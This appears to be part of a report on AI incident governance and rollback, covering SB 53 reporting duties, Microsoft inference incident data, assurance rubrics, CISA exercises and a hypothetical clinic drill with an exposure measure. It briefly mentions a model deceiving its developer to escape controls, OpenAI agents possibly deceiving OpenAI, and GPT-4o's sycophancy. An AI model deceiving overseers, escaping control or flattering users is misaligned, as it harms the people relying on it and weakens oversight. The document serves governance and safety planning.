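*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU's rules with California's SB 53, which covers only developers of frontier models. SB 53's incident rule requires these developers to report a problem but not to repair it. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York has adopted the same definition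 of a critical safety incident.

The definition is narrower than the EU's in some ways and wider in one. Theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, counts only if it causes death or injury. But a developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to escape its controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been harmed. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. The July intrusion at Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so it would probably qualify only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI in this way.

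### Gaps in incident reporting

Reports could help with correction even where the law does not require a repair, because an authority that receives several similar reports might trace them to a common model. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the main legal and voluntary frameworks and found several obstacles to this.

The frameworks differ on what to report. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers harm that has happened, not near misses. If a pharmacist stops a patient from taking a double dose, the clinic does not have to report it. Aviation and other mature high-risk fields collect near-miss reports systematically, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent. However, a duty to report every near miss would increase the work for both companies and authorities, particularly if staff have to read each report.

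The frameworks also have not settled whether harm caused by one model through many separate deployments counts as one incident or many. For a faulty base model with 1,000 derivatives, the answer could determine whether an authority sees one serious case or hundreds of small ones that appear unrelated.

The report forms are a further obstacle. The Commission's draft form for high-risk systems identifies the product by its registration and version numbers, which may not reveal the model inside it. A framework from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, includes a question about whether several systems interacted, but it is still unsettled how a report should describe what each one contributed. The Commission's form also has a field for the incident's end date but doesn't define that date. For the clinic, it could be the day it switched off the model or the day the last patient recovered.

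Companies cannot rely on automated monitoring to start the process either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They propose monitoring guidelines and a standard report template as starting points. A template that recorded the exact base model behind each system would make it easier to connect the clinic's report with reports from other derivatives, provided the clinic knew its system's base model.

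## What a tested procedure would require

A company that has to correct a faulty model, by law or for its own reasons, needs to know beforehand that its procedure works. Little of the published evidence comes from rehearsals, and the most detailed figures come from real incidents at Microsoft.

### How Microsoft resolved 156 incidents

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covers 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. Microsoft rates incidents from 0 (most critical) to 4. All 156 were rated 2 or 2.5, where 2.5 means an incident was as serious as a 2 but staff resolved it during business hours.

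About 60% of the incidents began in the inference engine, the software that loads a model and runs requests through it. Most were timeouts or cases where the engine ran out of resources. Another 20% came from infrastructure such as faulty machines, 16% from misconfigured models, and 4% from operational problems such as badly set alerts.

| Action that resolved the incident | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
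| None beyond monitoring | 75 | 48% |
| Hotfix (an urgent change to code or settings) | 44 | 28% |
| Adding capacity | 15 | 10% |
| Restarting machines | 14 | 9% |
| Sending traffic to healthy servers | 7 | 4% |
| Deleting a deployment | 1 | 1% |

Nearly half of the incidents needed no action, because the fault was temporary or the system recovered by itself. A company that rolled back at every alarm would make many needless changes. Some of the hotfixes may have been rollbacks, but rollback is not a separate category in the study, so the figures don't show how often Microsoft restored an earlier version or how well this worked.

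A quarter of the incidents in April lasted more than about 32 hours before engineers mitigated them, rising to about 49 hours in May. Hotfixes took longest because engineers had to validate them. Ranganathan and colleagues want Microsoft to automate more of the faster actions, such as restarts and traffic routing.

All 156 incidents produced an error code, which a server returns when a request fails, and monitoring detected 74% of them before a customer complained. The fault at the clinic would be harder to detect because the server records a successful request when model A recommends a double dose, so a monitor that counts failures would raise no alarm.

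### Having a rollback procedure and having tested it

A company can have a rollback procedure that nobody has ever tried. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, make this distinction in a rubric for outside assessors. One row covers what happens if a model causes harm:

- *Lagging*: the team has no system for responding to harm or for turning off or rolling back the model.
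- *Basic*: the team has a rollback procedure but may not have tested it or assigned roles.
- *Intermediate*: the team has tested the procedure, defined the roles and set up automated alerts.
- *Industry-leading*: the team also monitors in real time and keeps records of incidents, decisions and outcomes.

Under the grading rules, a system with a single Basic score cannot receive the highest overall rating. An otherwise excellent system would therefore not receive that rating if its rollback were untested.

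Kim and colleagues tried the framework on a private company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance. They interviewed 11 people who worked on or used these systems, and asked six outside experts about the framework. The rubric covers a team's process and its outcomes, and the outcome scores distinguish tested rollbacks from untested ones. Kim and colleagues collected no information on outcomes in the pilots, so the results don't show whether either organisation had tested a rollback.

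According to the interviews, staff had left both projects and taken knowledge with them, and three successive teams had worked on the housing system. Similar turnover could affect rollbacks, because a procedure that only its author can follow may fail once that person leaves.

Some experts said the framework would need changes, such as a new role for "integrators", to suit companies that, like the clinic, use other companies' models. One of these experts also could not imagine any of their previous employers or clients agreeing to an outside assessment, so the clinic may have to test itself.

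### Exercises and playbooks so far

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run two tabletop exercises in which participants talked through how they would respond to an invented AI incident. More than 50 experts spent four hours on the first, held in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Virginia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir also took part. Scale AI, which supplies training data, hosted the other.

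According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, participants practised sharing information about a multi-stage incident and examined their own response procedures. The exercise at Scale AI also tested a draft of CISA's *AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook* with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA has published only the scenario of the first exercise on its page about the series, and its stated aims mention neither rolling back a model nor open-weight derivatives.

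Tabletop exercises can show that two companies each expect the other to act. They are less useful for testing a rollback, because a participant can say "we would restore the previous version" without finding out that the provider has retired it.

CISA's playbook concerns collaboration between companies, the US government and international partners. Two other documents deal more directly with correcting a model. CoSAI published its incident-response framework on 18 November 2025, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025), and Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda in *AI Security Priorities* in July 2026.

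| | CoSAI's framework | Gekker and colleagues' agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | An incident commander answers for taking a model offline, and an AI engineer does it | Providers roll back, retrain or isolate models; deployers disable affected applications and contact providers |
| What triggers action | Monitoring, complaints or suppliers' alerts, which staff rank by severity, reach, legal exposure and effect on customers or patients | Left to future playbooks |
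| How to check recovery | Staff try to reproduce the attack and test performance and safety, and leaders approve key stages | Not specified |

CoSAI's example gives every role to someone within one organisation. At the clinic, an incident commander could take the fine-tuned model offline, but for models A and B could only stop the clinic from using them. Gekker and colleagues divide the work between companies, which suits the clinic better. But their list has no separate entry for organisations that make derivatives, and its main remedy for providers, returning to a "known-safe" version, does not affect weights people have already downloaded.

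Experts consulted for Gekker and colleagues' AI security agenda ranked incident-response playbooks third among their priorities for cost-effectiveness. The agenda describes current practice as fragmented and sometimes improvised, and recommends testing playbooks in exercises before many organisations adopt them. Several of its authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, but the recommendation is sensible regardless.

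### A drill for the clinic

CoSAI recommends quarterly tabletop exercises and also technical drills, in which staff carry out containment and recovery and measure how long they take. The clinic could run such a drill on a test copy of its assistant, with invented patients. At a time only the organiser knows, a small program starts replacing some answers from all three models with advice to take a double dose. The organiser plays any provider that declines to take part and decides when that provider has supplied a corrected model.

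The drill has ten steps. The time limits are invented.

| Step | What staff do | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | List each component's exact version, share of requests, owner and fallback | A colleague who didn't write the list confirms that it matches what is running, and every fallback answers a test request |
| Trigger | Report a dangerous answer | One confirmed answer starts the response within 15 minutes |
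| Authority | Decide to restrict the assistant | The person on duty can do this alone, and so can a deputy |
| Evidence | Save the logs, settings and model files | A colleague can tell from the saved copy which model and version gave each wrong answer |
| Containment | Hold messages about medicines for a nurse | Within 30 minutes of the report, none of 50 test messages about medicines gets an automatic answer |
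| Failover | Move requests to a model that has passed the checks below | That model handles the traffic of the clinic's busiest hour without failures |
| Correction | Restore, repair or remove each faulty component | Every component has either passed the checks or receives no requests |
| Notice | Tell the providers, the cloud host, the open model's publisher and the patients | A named person at each company confirms receipt within one working day, and staff have identified every affected test patient |
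| Checks before return | Ask 200 questions about missed tablets three times each, and run the general test messages | No answer recommends a double dose, new errors stay below an agreed limit, and someone who didn't make the repair approves the results |
| Review | Go through the timeline and the failures | Within two weeks, staff have repeated and passed every step they failed |

One dangerous answer is enough to start the response because a double dose can do serious harm. For a milder fault, such as clumsy wording, the clinic could wait to see whether it persists.

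CoSAI advises copying evidence before containment, but patients would keep receiving bad advice while staff copied large model files. The clinic can avoid this by first stopping the automatic deletion of logs, which takes a minute, then holding the messages, and then copying the files before anyone changes them. The logs must include the original answers, because a model may not give the same answer again. The clinic can't copy models A and B, so it should record their exact names and ask the providers to keep the faulty versions.

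Each component needs its own correction. For model A, staff try to request the previous snapshot by name. For model B, they need help from both its provider and the cloud host. The fine-tuned model takes longest because the fault is in its base model and also in the clinic's older copies. Staff have to fine-tune a corrected base or apply a patch, then restore the matching adapter and search index as a set. They should also test whether they can reinstall the gateway from its lockfile, even though it isn't faulty in this scenario.

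The clinic can only partly rehearse the corrections to models A and B. It can test whether an older snapshot still works and whether anyone at the provider replies to a report. Only the providers can test how quickly they could replace a model for all their customers.

Microsoft warns that the same prompt may get a different answer later, so the checks repeat each question. Suppose a model recommends a double dose in one in 200 answers about missed tablets. If the answers are independent, the chance of seeing this at least once in 600 answers is about 95% (1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰). The real chance is somewhat lower because repeated answers to the same question tend to be alike.

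A model could still pass with a fault that rare. If 50 of the clinic's 1,000 daily messages are about missed tablets, the model would give dangerous advice about once every four days. A nurse should therefore keep reviewing a sample of answers for some weeks after the model returns.

### Measuring exposure

The drill also gives the clinic a correction time for each component. The clinic can combine these into one figure, *exposure*, by multiplying each component's share of requests by the hours until those requests go to a corrected component, and then adding up the results:

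exposure = Σ (share of requests × hours until corrected)

The unit is a full-traffic hour, equivalent to sending every request to a faulty component for one hour. Counting starts when the fault begins. The organiser of a drill knows that time, but in a real incident it may be unknown.

Suppose the clinic's three models take 2, 48 and 240 hours to correct. These times are invented, though 48 hours is close to Microsoft's figure for the slowest quarter of incidents in May 2025. The last column shows what happens if the clinic moves the fine-tuned model's requests to the corrected model A after four hours.

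| Component | Share | Hours until corrected | Exposure | Exposure with the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Model B | 30% | 48 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Fine-tuned model | 20% | 240 | 48.0 | 0.8 |
| Total | | | 63.4 | 16.2 |

The smallest component causes about three quarters of the exposure. Halving the time for model A, which handles the most requests, would save only half a full-traffic hour, while the switch saves 47.2. If the clinic also moved model B's requests to A after four hours, the total would fall to 3.0 full-traffic hours, but the clinic would then depend on a single model.

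At 1,000 messages a day, the switch reduces the number of messages sent to a faulty model from about 2,640 to 675. Of these, the number about missed tablets falls from about 132 to 34.

Exposure leaves out several things that matter:

- *Severity.* An hour of clumsy wording counts as much as an hour of dangerous advice. The measure also ignores how often a faulty model gives a wrong answer.
- *Partial containment.* If a nurse checks every message about medicines, hardly any patients will receive the bad advice, but the score stays the same until the clinic corrects or replaces the models.
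- *Irreversible actions.* The score stops rising when the clinic corrects the last component, even if patients have already taken a double dose. After an attack on the gateway, it would stop when staff installed a clean version, even if the thieves still had working keys.
- *Faults in the replacement.* The measure treats corrected model A as perfect.

Faults in the replacement could change the clinic's decision. Suppose that on 6% of the fine-tuned model's messages, model A would make a mistake that the fine-tuned model would not. Over the 236 hours after the switch, A would make about 118 new mistakes, while the switch would keep about 98 questions about missed tablets away from the faulty model. The switch is still worthwhile if the new mistakes are mostly failed bookings, but not if they include wrong advice about other medicines. The clinic therefore needs its regression tests as well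 as the exposure score.

### Objections to drills

Drills take staff time. The exercise at Microsoft's offices took more than 200 hours of experts' time in one afternoon. If five of the clinic's staff spent half a day on a drill every quarter, that would be about 80 hours a year, which is a lot for a small organisation. The clinic could save time by having a program send a test request to every fallback each week, and running the full drill only once a year and after replacing a major component. A business whose assistant only books appointments could reasonably do less.

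A drill about double doses can't show that staff would notice a fault they had never imagined. OpenAI's release tests missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o because none of them measured it. But the drill can reveal problems that would delay the correction of almost any fault, such as a retired snapshot, an out-of-date contact or a missing password. CoSAI also advises changing the scenario each time. After a drill about bad advice, the clinic could rehearse a compromised gateway, which would rule out failover, or the sudden withdrawal of model A.

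A more serious objection is that practising fast rollbacks may encourage staff to restore an old version without asking what was wrong with it. The GPT-4o rollback brought back a milder form of the same fault, and LiteLLM users who returned to version 1.82.6 got a version with a separate security flaw. The drill therefore includes the same checks for an old version as for a new one. If these checks take an hour, they add half a full-traffic hour to the exposure when the faulty model A keeps answering in the meantime, and none when staff answer A's messages themselves.

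The clinic should also record the known faults of each fallback in its inventory and update that record before every drill, since people may have found new flaws in a version they considered sound a year ago. If every available version has a serious flaw, staff should keep answering the affected messages themselves until a better one arrives.
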